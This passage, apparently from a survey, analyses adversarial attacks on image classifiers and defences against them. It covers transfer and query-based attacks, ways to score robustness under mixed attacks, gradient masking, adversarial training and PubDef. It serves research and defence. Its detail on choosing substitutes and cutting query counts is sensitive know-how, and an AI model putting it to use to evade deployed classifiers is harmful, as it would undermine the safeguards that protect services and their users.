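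*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes a test of the adaptive attack with a much larger substitute. The researchers gave the attacker all of the CIFAR-10 training data and used ViT-B-32 as the substitute, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is a larger version of ImageNet. Convolutional substitutes worked less well against their defence, which combines several models. The attack took so much computation that they ran it only on CIFAR-10.

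An attacker can also spend queries on individual images instead of on labels for training. Suya and colleagues tested a simple combination for an attacker who sees all of the target model's scores and has four substitutes. The attacker first crafts examples on the substitutes and submits them. For those that fail, they run Square Attack, a random search guided by the target model's scores:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries per image |
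|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, which uses the substitutes' gradients to guide its search | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack on the failures | 100% | 117 |

The attack averaged 117 queries, so most examples probably transferred immediately, without a search. This attacker has more information than the mixed attacker, who sees only labels, so these query counts don't apply to the mixed attack.

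## How do the mix of attacks and the share of inputs attacked change measured robustness?

An attack success rate is measured only on inputs that an attacker has altered. A classifier in use also receives ordinary inputs, and the altered ones may come from several attackers with different algorithms and goals. To estimate overall accuracy, an evaluator has to assume what share of inputs attackers alter and which attacks they use. Those assumptions can change which of two defences looks better.

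### The share of inputs attacked

Write $p_d$ for a defence's accuracy on clean inputs and $\alpha$ for the success rate of an untargeted attack, counted only over inputs that the defence first classifies correctly. If an attacker alters a random share $q$ of all inputs, the overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,p_d + q\,p_d(1-\alpha) = p_d(1-q\alpha).$$

Mahmood and colleagues use the case $q=1$, in which the attacker alters everything. They compare the result with $p$, the clean accuracy of the undefended network:

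$$\delta = p - p_d(1-\alpha) = (p-p_d) + p_d\,\alpha.$$

The first term is the accuracy lost by adding the defence, and the second is the accuracy lost to the attack. A smaller $\delta$ is better. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network has $p = 0.93$ and $\alpha = 0.72$ under the mixed attack, so its $\delta$ is 0.67. BUZz-8, which accepts a label only if eight networks agree, has $p_d = 0.76$ and $\alpha = 0.07$, so its $\delta$ is 0.22.

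BUZz-8 is therefore far better under constant attack, but the order changes when attacks are less common. Putting the paper's figures into the formula gives these overall accuracies:

| Defence | No attacks | 10% attacked | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 86% | 76% | 60% | 26% |
| One network, rejecting scores below 0.95 | 85% | 83% | 80% | 75% | 65% |
| BUZz-4 | 81% | 80% | 78% | 75% | 70% |
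| BUZz-8 | 76% | 75% | 75% | 73% | 71% |

With $\alpha_0$ for the attack's success against the undefended network and $\alpha_d$ for its success against the defence, the two are equally accurate at

$$q^* = \frac{p-p_d}{p\,\alpha_0 - p_d\,\alpha_d} = \frac{0.17}{0.670-0.053} \approx 0.28.$$

BUZz-8 is worth using only if attackers alter more than about 28% of inputs. BUZz-4 is worth using above 22%, and BUZz-8 outperforms it only above 83%. The single network with a threshold is worth using above 17%, but Mahmood and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft high-confidence examples to get past it.

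Few services are likely to have a quarter of their inputs attacked, but the calculation treats every error as equally harmful. If a successful attack is $c$ times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share is $q^*/c$, or about 3% for BUZz-8 when $c = 10$.

The break-even share also depends on how the evaluator scores rejections. Mahmood and colleagues count a rejection (a null label) of an altered image as correct, but only if the defence classified the clean version correctly. BUZz-8 fails on 24% of clean images. If it rejected all of them, and still rejected them after an attack, counting those rejections as correct would raise its accuracy under constant attack from 71% to 95% and lower the break-even share to 20%.

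Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2023), in *DAD++*, varied the attacked share in an experiment. Their defence protects an existing classifier without using its training data. A detector estimates whether each image is adversarial, and a filter then removes fine, high-frequency detail, removing more from images that look suspicious. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 attacked with PGD, the accuracies on clean and altered images give these overall figures:

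| Share attacked | Clean images | Altered images | Overall | Overall without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 91.6% | 35.5% | 72.9% | 62.0% |
| One half | 91.4% | 33.6% | 62.5% | 46.7% |
| Two thirds | 92.9% | 31.9% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

Overall accuracy falls by 21 points from the first row to the last, although accuracy on each kind of image changes by less than four points. Most of the fall comes from changes in the test set's composition, so overall accuracy means little unless the share of images attacked is also known.

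The smaller changes arise instead because the detector adapts to the unlabelled images it receives, so its error rates depend on the share attacked. The formula does not allow for this. When altered images outnumbered clean ones two to one, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of clean images and missed 13% of altered ones. With the proportions reversed, it wrongly flagged 8% of clean images and missed 7% of altered ones.

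### Adding targeted attacks

Suppose that a share $\tau$ of the altered inputs carry a targeted attack and the rest an untargeted one. With success rates $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_u$, the attackers reach their goals at the rate

$$\alpha_{\text{mix}} = \tau\,\alpha_t + (1-\tau)\,\alpha_u.$$

The highest attack success rates against Mahmood and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network were $\alpha_t = 0.19$ for targeted attacks and $\alpha_u = 0.72$ for untargeted ones. An even mix of the two succeeds 45.5% of the time, and a mix with 80% targeted attacks succeeds 29.6% of the time. The network looks safer as the targeted share $\tau$ rises, even though neither the network nor the attacks have changed.

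One minus this rate can overstate the network's accuracy, because a targeted attack can miss its target class and still cause an error. Suppose attackers alter 1,000 images that the network classified correctly when clean, using untargeted attacks on half and targeted attacks on the other half. They succeed on 360 untargeted and 95 targeted images, which leaves 545 failures. But 405 of those failures are targeted attacks, and the network may have misclassified some of those images too, so the total number misclassified could be anywhere from 455 to 860.

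The difference can be very large: in Inkawhich and colleagues' "geyser" test, the defence success rate was 93.4%, but the classifiers' error rate was 83.7%. To calculate accuracy, an evaluator needs the share $e_t$ of targeted attacks that cause any error:

$$\text{accuracy} = p_d\big(1 - q\,[\tau e_t + (1-\tau)\alpha_u]\big).$$

Mahmood and colleagues also calculate $\delta$ for targeted attacks, using $\alpha_t$ in place of $e_t$. They get 0.18 for the undefended network and 0.19 for BUZz-8, which suggests that having no defence is slightly better. They explain that a targeted perturbation must cross the regions of other classes, so these regions already act like a buffer zone. This is a fair account of why the attacker fails, but an image that lands in another class's region gets a wrong label rather than the null label it would get in one of BUZz's buffer zones.

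Counting those errors would probably reverse the order. If 63% of the errors went to the target class, in line with Waseda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, $e_t$ would be about 0.30 for the undefended network and 0.05 for BUZz-8. The accuracy losses would then be 0.28 and 0.21. Mahmood and colleagues recommend judging a defence by its $\delta$ for untargeted attacks, which avoids the problem.

### Average, best attack or any attack

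An evaluator who runs several attacks on the same images can summarise the results in three ways. Suppose that one attack fools a classifier on 30% of images and another on 25%:

- The average is 27.5%. It describes attackers who use the two methods equally often.
- The best single attack reaches 30%. It describes an attacker who must choose one method for all images.
- The per-input union counts an image if either attack fools the classifier on it. It describes an attacker who can try both, or who knows which will work on each image.

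The two rates alone do not determine the union, because the overlap also matters:

$$\Pr[A \cup B] = \Pr[A] + \Pr[B] - \Pr[A \cap B].$$

The union is 30% if the second attack succeeds only where the first does, 47.5% if their successes are independent, and 55% if they never succeed on the same image. Mamede and colleagues computed their oracle for deepfake detectors as this kind of union, taken over substitutes as well as attacks.

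Papers use "worst case" for both the second and the third summary. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses it for the error rate against an adversary who picks the worst perturbation for each input, which is the union. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) defines the worst-case error as the highest error rate of any single attack. In the example, the worst-case error could be as high as 55% under the first definition but is always 30% under the second.

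The union is closest to the usual meaning of robustness, that no allowed change fools the classifier. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) give three reasons why a single attack underestimates the true risk in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The attack searches only one set of changes, such as those within an $L_\infty$ budget. It maximises a substitute for the error count, usually cross-entropy, and it may fail to find that maximum.

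The second reason is that an attack can raise the loss without changing the predicted label. Suppose there are three classes, and an attack leaves the probabilities at 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of the others. The cross-entropy is 0.92 and the label is still correct. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 give a wrong label but a lower loss, 0.80, so maximizing the loss favors the first result. Xia and colleagues found failed attacks on an adversarially trained network in which the loss had risen as much as in successful attacks, but no wrong class had become dominant. They recommend testing several types of perturbation and several losses. Adding an attack can only increase the share of inputs fooled by at least one attack, whereas adding a weak one lowers the average success rate.

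Repeating one attack with small variations also increases the share of images on which at least one attempt succeeds. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability of White-box Perturbations*, added random changes to each image before running MI-FGSM on a substitute, and made five candidates per image. Counting an image as a success if any candidate worked raised the success rate by an average of 9.6 percentage points across 32 combinations of substitute and target. The average gain was about 12 points without the eight combinations that used the same architecture for both, where success was already close to 100%. The success rate for MI-FGSM therefore also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes per image.

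### Mixed test sets and unions in experiments

Nayak and colleagues tested DAD++ on mixtures of attacks. One test set drew its altered images equally from PGD and AutoAttack, and another drew 20% from PGD, 40% from AutoAttack and 40% from BIM. With a detector first trained on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images was 33.6% for either PGD or AutoAttack alone, 32.6% for the even mixture and 30.7% for the three-way mixture. They conclude that mixing attacks does not affect the defence's performance.

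Testing a fixed classifier on a mixture of attacks adds nothing to testing each attack separately, because accuracy on the mixture is the weighted average of the separate accuracies. The mixed test is informative here because the detector adapts to the images it receives, and several attacks at once might have made it less accurate. But each image carries only one attack, so the test doesn't measure robustness against an attacker who can choose the most effective of the three for each image.

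Tramèr and Boneh measured both the average and the union, using attacks with full access to the network. On CIFAR-10 they combined $L_\infty$ noise with $L_1$ noise, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, and separately with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They trained some networks on one type of perturbation and others on two. The "avg" method trains on an adversarial example of each type for every image, and the "max" method only on the one with the highest loss. Accuracies on 1,000 test images were:

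| Trained on | $L_\infty$ and $L_1$: average | $L_\infty$ and $L_1$: union | $L_\infty$ and rotation: average | $L_\infty$ and rotation: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ noise only | 44.9% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| The other type only | 60.0% | 53.1% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 62.5% | 59.4% | 73.0% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 64.1% | 61.1% | 72.4% | 65.7% |

The network trained only on rotations had an average accuracy of 41.3% and a union accuracy of zero. It classified about 83% of rotated images correctly but none of those with $L_\infty$ noise, so an attacker who can choose the attack always succeeds.

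The average and union errors are much closer for the networks trained on both types. With the "max" method and the two kinds of noise, the average error is 35.9% and the union error is 38.9%, so both attacks must succeed on 32.9% of images. If their successes were independent, the union error would be about 59%. Tramèr and Boneh infer that, on most images, these networks resist either all the perturbation types or none of them. Training on both types still involved a trade-off. Two networks each trained on one kind of noise reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against that kind, so a single network that matched both could have had a union accuracy of 66.2%, but the network trained on both reached 61.1%.

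How well a union of attacks measures robustness depends on which attacks it includes. On MNIST, networks trained on $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ noise appeared to resist gradient-based $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks, but attacks that use no gradients reduced the accuracy of the "max" network to 52%. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so the gradient-based attacks had no gradient to use. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that the accuracies Tramèr and Boneh reported might fall further if the attacks were restarted from several random points. Tramèr and Boneh's paper, however, lists 40 restarts for the main gradient attacks on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

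An attacker can also combine two perturbations in one image, spending a share $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of the other. Against a linear classifier, this is no stronger than choosing between two kinds of noise. If the best perturbations of each kind lower the correct class's score by $m_1$ and $m_2$, the combination lowers it by

$$\beta m_1 + (1-\beta)m_2 \le \max(m_1, m_2).$$

Rotation does not simply add to the pixels, so the argument does not hold for it. The combination reduced the accuracy of the "max" network from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. For the two kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Even a union over separate attacks can therefore underestimate what an attacker can do by combining them.

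Dai and colleagues tested many more attacks, running nine types at 20 strengths each against 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks. The types included three kinds of pixel noise, colour changes, small movements of pixels and distortions based on JPEG compression. They scored each network on each attack by dividing its accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack, then multiplying by 100. The highest average score was 67.76, but the highest worst-case score was only 3.30. Because a ResNet-18's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a score of 3.30 means the network's accuracy was at most 3.3% on its worst attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

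The average and worst-case scores also rank the networks differently. The network with the best average score had trained on three kinds of noise with extra data. The network with the best worst-case score was not among the top three on average score. When Dai and colleagues trained one kind of network for longer, its average score rose but its worst-case score fell. They traced the fall to elastic attacks, which warp the image. An average over all 180 attacks gives each type the same weight, but an attacker can choose just the type that works best. However, the test was hard for the defences, since none had trained on all the attacks.

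### When both sides randomise

In these evaluations, the researcher chooses the mix of attacks. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, derive it from a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker knows all the available defences in full but does not know which one the defender will use on a given input. An invented example shows why this uncertainty helps the defender. The entries are the classifier's accuracy:

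| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 20% | 80% |
| Defence B | 70% | 30% |

A defender who always uses A can count on only 20%, and one who always uses B on 30%. But if the defender picks A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, the expected accuracy is 50% under either attack. An attacker who uses each attack half the time also holds either defence to 50%, so neither side can do better by changing its proportions. This is a Nash equilibrium. With $R_{d,a}$ for the accuracy of defence $d$ under attack $a$, the defender finds the probabilities $\lambda_d$ by solving a linear program:

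$$\max_{\lambda,\,r}\; r \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d \lambda_d R_{d,a} \ge r \text{ for every attack } a, \qquad \sum_d \lambda_d = 1.$$

Randomising between defences helps only if attacks transfer poorly from one to another. If a third attack in the example reduced the accuracy of both A and B to 40%, no choice of probabilities could guarantee more than 40%. Rathbun and colleagues found that attacks tailored to one defence fooled others only 21.6% of the time on average. They then built MAGE, an attack that combines the gradients of several defences, and added it to the game.

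On CIFAR-10, the most robust single defence had 45% accuracy under the strongest attack in the study, and the randomised combination had 63%. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 11% and 24.5%. When the defender could also combine the votes of several models and reject an image if no label had the most votes, accuracy under attack rose to 82.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.4% on Tiny ImageNet. These figures count a rejected adversarial example as a success for the defence. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.2% to 82.9%.

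Without a penalty for rejecting unaltered images, the defender could reject every image and score 100% under attack. Rathbun and colleagues prevent this by adding "no change" to the list of attacks. The guarantee $r$ then also covers accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy), but it does not depend on how often real users send them. A defender who expects few attacks might prefer higher clean accuracy and a weaker guarantee.

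The rejection rule also makes untargeted attacks more like targeted ones, because an attacker who only wants an error now has to make the models agree on one wrong label. A modified attack, MAGE-D, first tries an untargeted attack. If that fails, it takes the wrong labels that individual models gave and runs a targeted attack towards each. Rathbun and colleagues report that this increased MAGE's success rate against ordinary models with this voting rule by 50% on CIFAR-10 and 85.3% on Tiny ImageNet. The guarantee holds only for the listed attacks, and adding a new attack can either lower the guarantee or leave it unchanged.

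All these accuracies are for a single submission. If a service picks a defence at random for each submission, an attacker can resubmit the same image until one misclassifies it. If every image had a 63% chance of a correct label on each independent try, the attacker would have a 90% chance of at least one success in five tries. The real figure would be lower, because some images fool none of the defences.

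### Attackers who need only some successes

A success rate over a random sample of images applies to an attacker who has to use the images they are given, but many attackers can choose which images to attack. For example, someone who wants ten misclassified photographs out of a hundred can look for the ten easiest.

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, studied this kind of attacker. They assumed that the target model returns all its scores and that the attacker already has several substitutes. The attacker first crafts a targeted example on the substitutes and submits it. If it fails, they use it as the starting point for a search that queries the target model, instead of starting from the clean image. The researchers compared the two starting points with two search methods, NES and AutoZOOM, which both estimate the target's gradient from its scores. The goal was always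 the least likely class:

| Dataset and search | Direct transfer | Success from clean image | Success from transferred example | Queries per success, clean image | Queries per success, transferred example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 91.3% | 98.9% | 1,610 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 92.9% | 98.2% | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 63.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1,091 | 340 |
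| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 100% | 100% | 18,797 | 14,430 |

An adversarial example that fails to transfer can still be a useful starting point for a query-based attack. On CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM needed an average of 781 queries when it started from examples that had failed to transfer directly, compared with 2,143 when it started from clean images. On ImageNet, almost no examples transferred directly, but the better starting points still saved 23% of the queries. In untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, ordinary substitutes saved only 4% of AutoZOOM's queries, while adversarially trained substitutes saved about 20%.

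Query counts vary widely around these averages. Attacks on about 636 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images succeeded with one query each, and most of the other images needed hundreds. An attacker who needs 600 successes can therefore submit one transfer example per image and stop, using fewer than two queries per success instead of 276. On ImageNet, Suya and colleagues chose which images to attack first instead of taking them at random, which cut the queries needed for ten successes from 100 images by over 70%.

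Choosing the inputs also changes the break-even calculation, because $p_d(1-q\alpha)$ assumes that the attacker picks at random. If the attacker could tell in advance which inputs would succeed, none of their effort would be wasted until they ran out of vulnerable inputs, and accuracy would be

$$p_d - \min(q,\; p_d\,\alpha).$$

If attackers could pick inputs on which their attack would succeed, altering 10% of inputs would reduce the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 83%, compared with 86% if they chose inputs at random. BUZz-8 has few vulnerable inputs, so its accuracy could not fall below 71% however many inputs they altered. It would become more accurate than the undefended network once they altered about 22% of inputs, compared with 28% if they chose at random. Real attackers would fall between these two cases, because testing an example on their own models only imperfectly predicts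 whether it will transfer.

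## How well do defences hold against transfer attacks?

BUZz protects a classifier by rejecting inputs, which costs a lot of clean accuracy. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, changes the network's weights instead. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* writes its goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

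where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The inner maximum is an attack: it finds the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the attacked images. In practice, the developer runs a few PGD steps against the current network for each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results. If the true maximum for an image stayed below 0.69, the correct label would keep a probability above 50% under every allowed change. PGD only approximates that maximum, so the training gives no such guarantee.

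On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 and seven PGD steps, the trained network had these accuracies:

| Where the attacker crafts the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| An ordinary network of the same architecture | 86.0% |
| A separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| The target model itself | 50.0% |

Transfer attacks from an ordinary substitute lowered the network's accuracy by about one percentage point, while those from a robust copy lowered it by 23. An attack with 20 steps and full access to the network reduced accuracy to 45.8%. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean images, where the same architecture reached 95.2% after ordinary training.

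### Gradient masking

Running several PGD steps for every training image takes a lot of computation. For ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues therefore approximated the inner maximum with a single step towards the least likely class. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that this shortcut can produce a network that only looks robust. Training can lower the loss on single-step examples in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can bend so sharply around each image that a single step no longer finds the damaging changes:

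$$J(\theta, x_{\text{single step}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The second outcome is an example of *gradient masking*. For instance, the loss might rise slightly to the left of an image and then fall, while to the right it dips slightly and then climbs steeply. The gradient at the image points left, so a large step that way fails, although a large step right would fool the network. An attacker who uses the gradient of an undefended substitute may well step right instead.

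Tramèr and colleagues tested defences against transfer attacks on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives total error rates, which include the networks' mistakes on clean images. The last column gives the worst result from 20 transfer attacks, all crafted on ordinary networks.

| Network and training | Clean | Single step, full access | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
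| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For the networks with single-step training, transferred examples caused more errors than the white-box attack. An attacker with the weights could also submit the transferred examples, so the white-box attack must have missed some adversarial examples. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the error rate of the single-step Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random step raised it only to 58.3%. The network's gradients were larger on average than those of the ordinary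 Inception v3, so their direction, rather than their size, weakened the white-box attack.

A defence can also have no gradient at all, like Ding and colleagues' random forest, which resisted a direct attack but not transferred examples.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Single-step training goes wrong because the weights affect both the classifier's outputs and the strength of the attack it trains on. Ensemble adversarial training reduces this dependence. In each batch, the developer takes adversarial examples from either the network being trained or one of several fixed, already trained networks. Training can't weaken the examples from the fixed networks, so the new network has to learn to classify them.

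For Inception-ResNet v2, this brought the worst transfer error down to 27.0%, about seven points above its clean error rate. The networks were still not robust to an attacker with full access, and did about as badly against many-step attacks and the random-step attack as the networks with single-step training.

The transfer result also depends on the substitutes, which were ordinary networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one ensemble-trained network with examples from another and found no weakness. But neither network withstands many-step attacks, so this is little evidence about substitutes that do.

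In the final round of the 2017 competition, most of the leading defences built on the released ensemble-trained network. The winning defence had an average accuracy of 95.3% over all attacks, but its accuracy was only 11.8% against the attack that lowered it most. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network.

### Recent attacks on robust networks

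Researchers still test most new transfer attacks on undefended or weakly defended networks. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks against an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, using ordinary networks as substitutes. The tests used 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4, a quarter of the usual budget for transfer attacks. BASES also queries the target model to adjust the weights it gives to ten substitutes, and TREMBA queries it to guide a search.

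| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 57.8% | 1.5% |
| Diverse Inputs | 71.3% | 1.9% |
| Admix | 99.95% | 2.5% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% |

The 99.95% figure for Admix is probably a mistake, because another table in the paper gives 77.9% at the same budget and 98.3% at four times that budget. The drop to 2.5% is very large either way.

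The robust network was still vulnerable to other attacks. AutoAttack, which had full access to the network, succeeded 43.8% of the time, and Square Attack, which queries the target and needs no substitute, succeeded about 16% of the time. Adversarial examples within the budget were therefore common, but the transfer attacks found few of them.

Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine defended networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Against the newest ones, which combine adversarial training with extensive pretraining and data augmentation, almost every transfer attack had a success rate of about 1% or less. Among networks with the same type of defence, size had no consistent effect on transfer.

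### Matching the target model's robustness

The results change when the attacker also uses a robust network as the substitute. Djilani and colleagues compared an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with an adversarially trained version. For BASES, they replaced the ten ordinary substitutes with this robust network and a robust Swin-B.

| Target model | MI-FGSM, ordinary substitute | MI-FGSM, robust substitute | BASES, ordinary | BASES, robust | AutoAttack, full access |
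|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 51.6% | 16.0% | 81.1% | 17.9% | – |
| ResNet-18, robust | 1.0% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 12.0% | 50.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, robust | 0.6% | 9.7% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L, robust | 0.5% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 12.6% | 26.0% |
| ConvNeXt V2 and Swin-L, mixed | 2.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 11.8% | 25.5% |

Against Swin-L, MI-FGSM reached a third of the white-box success rate with the robust substitute and 2% of it with the ordinary one, a difference of about 17 times. The BASES results may somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the robust Swin-B was trained by the same developers with the same method as two of the targets.

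The likely reason is how well the two models' gradients align. An attack on an ordinary substitute uses much of its perturbation budget to change fragile features. Adversarial training makes the target insensitive to many of those features, so the attack has little effect. A robust substitute is also insensitive to them, so the attacker has to change features that the target still uses. Djilani and colleagues measured the cosines between gradients on 1,000 images and found that robust targets were better aligned with robust substitutes than with ordinary ones, even when the architectures differed greatly.

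LGV provides a check on this explanation. It first retrains the substitute at a high learning rate and collects several versions of it. When the researchers started from the robust WideResNet, this retraining destroyed its robustness, and the collected versions had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. LGV then fooled Swin-L only 1.6% of the time but the undefended ResNet-50 81.3% of the time, much as it would with an ordinary substitute.

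The defence in the last row of the table, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, also fits this pattern. Ordinary substitutes fooled it more often than they fooled Swin-L, but MI-FGSM with the robust substitute fooled it less often.

### One substitute for a family of defences

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), by a different group from the February benchmark, tests whether defences of the same kind share weaknesses. The attacker has one substitute model and makes no queries. The main tests are untargeted, with a budget of 4 and 500 images or questions that the systems get right when clean. The study uses plain PGD so that any transfer would come from similarities between the defences rather than from a sophisticated attack.

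They first compared four adversarially trained classifiers: a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-B, a ViT-B and a Swin-B. The robust ResNet-50 misclassified 6.8% to 7.4% of examples crafted on the other three, but only 0.4% of those crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50. Matching the training therefore helped the attacker more than matching the architecture. Plain PGD transferred between robust classifiers about as well as OPS, the best untargeted method in the February benchmark (5.8% against 5.9% on average).

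The pattern was similar for a system that answers questions about images. The researchers kept its language model fixed and changed only the network that processes the image. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary image network succeeded against the three robust ones only 0% to 0.6% of the time. Examples made on one robust network succeeded against another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, close to the 12.8% to 13.8% for an attacker with full access.

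The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", fits its third group of defences best. These are *purifiers*, which try to clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The researchers tested eight, including a simple averaging filter, JPEG compression and five methods based on diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it. Examples crafted on the bare classifier fooled the purified systems 16% of the time on average. Examples crafted through a lightweight diffusion purifier called DDIM fooled them 79% of the time. (The paper's own average of 80.4% includes the classifier without a purifier.)

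However, the substitute and target systems used the same classifier, so the attacker already had most of the target system. An attacker who also has to guess the classifier could succeed much less often. Even with the same classifier, examples crafted through the averaging filter fooled DiffPure, one of the diffusion purifiers, only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for DDIM.

Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a substitute with few sensitive pixels. For a classifier, they label each pixel value as positive, negative or insensitive, depending on the sign of its gradient and whether the gradient's size exceeds a threshold. For a purifier, they add random noise to the image and record where the output still responds to it. The target is more likely to share the substitute's sensitive pixels when there are only a few. If the substitute is sensitive almost everywhere, the attack will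 use many pixels that a stronger defence smooths or ignores.

The rule explains why DDIM was a better substitute than the averaging filter, but it doesn't hold for every target. A robust network has fewer sensitive pixels than an ordinary one, yet in *RobustBlack* it was the worse substitute for an undefended ResNet-50. An attacker who knows the target is undefended may do better with an ordinary substitute, at least at a budget of 4.

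### Tests that overstate or understate transfer

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual test, an untargeted attack with a budget of 16, overstates how much models have in common. They repeated it under stricter conditions, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute. The table gives average success on three other undefended networks:

| Attack | Untargeted, budget 16 | Untargeted, budget 4 | Targeted, budget 16 |
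|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

They think many attacks succeed at the larger budget because the image is damaged enough to confuse any classifier. This is plausible, but a smaller budget weakens every attack, including one that uses directions the models share. Random noise of the same size would test more directly how much damage alone can do.

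In one case from the same experiments, the usual test understates transfer. With the ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute, PGD at a budget of 16 fooled ConvNeXt-B on 8.8% of images and ViT-B on 3.0%. With a robust Swin-B as the substitute, the rates were 68.0% and 71.4%. The researchers cite the high rates as further evidence of overstatement, but testing with only the ResNet-50 as the substitute would have badly underestimated plain PGD. The change of architecture may account for part of the difference. Springer and colleagues' slightly robust substitutes also did well against ordinary targets at this budget.

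An ordinary substitute understates the risk to defended targets even at a budget of 4, as the rates of 0.4% and about 7% for the robust ResNet-50 illustrate.

### PubDef: training against public models

If attackers mostly download their substitutes, a defender can download the same models and train against them. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) treat this as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack algorithm, and the defender tries to keep accuracy high whatever the attacker picks.

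In a simple version, the defender trains four networks, each against PGD examples from one public model, and picks one at random for each input. The best probabilities guarantee an average accuracy of 73.0%. The defender does better by training a single network on all the attacks:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[J(\theta,x,y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, J(\theta, x'_i, y)\Big].$$

Here $x'_i$ is the image altered by attack $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the weight on that attack. With equal weights, accuracy against the four attacks ranged from 90.4% to 96.3%. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best strategies for this version of the game, so the researchers use simple rules, such as picking one attack at random at each training step.

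Unlike in standard adversarial training, the altered images don't depend on $\theta$, so the defender can make them once and reuse them. The researchers estimate that this roughly halves the training time over 50 passes through the data.

The choice of public models matters more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues sort the models into four groups by training method: normal training, training against $L_\infty$ attacks, training against $L_2$ attacks, and training against image corruptions such as blur. They train PubDef on one model from each group, or from three groups for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where $L_2$-trained models are scarce. Leaving out the $L_2$ model lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 percentage points, and leaving out the corruption model lowered it by 31.7. Using all 24 public models instead of four added only about one point. The evidence on matching also showed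 that a substitute's training method matters a great deal.

They tested PubDef with 11 algorithms on each of the 24 public models, which makes 264 attacks. The accuracy under attack is for the single most successful one:

| Dataset | Clean: undefended | Clean: adversarial training | Clean: PubDef | Attacked: adversarial training | Attacked: PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
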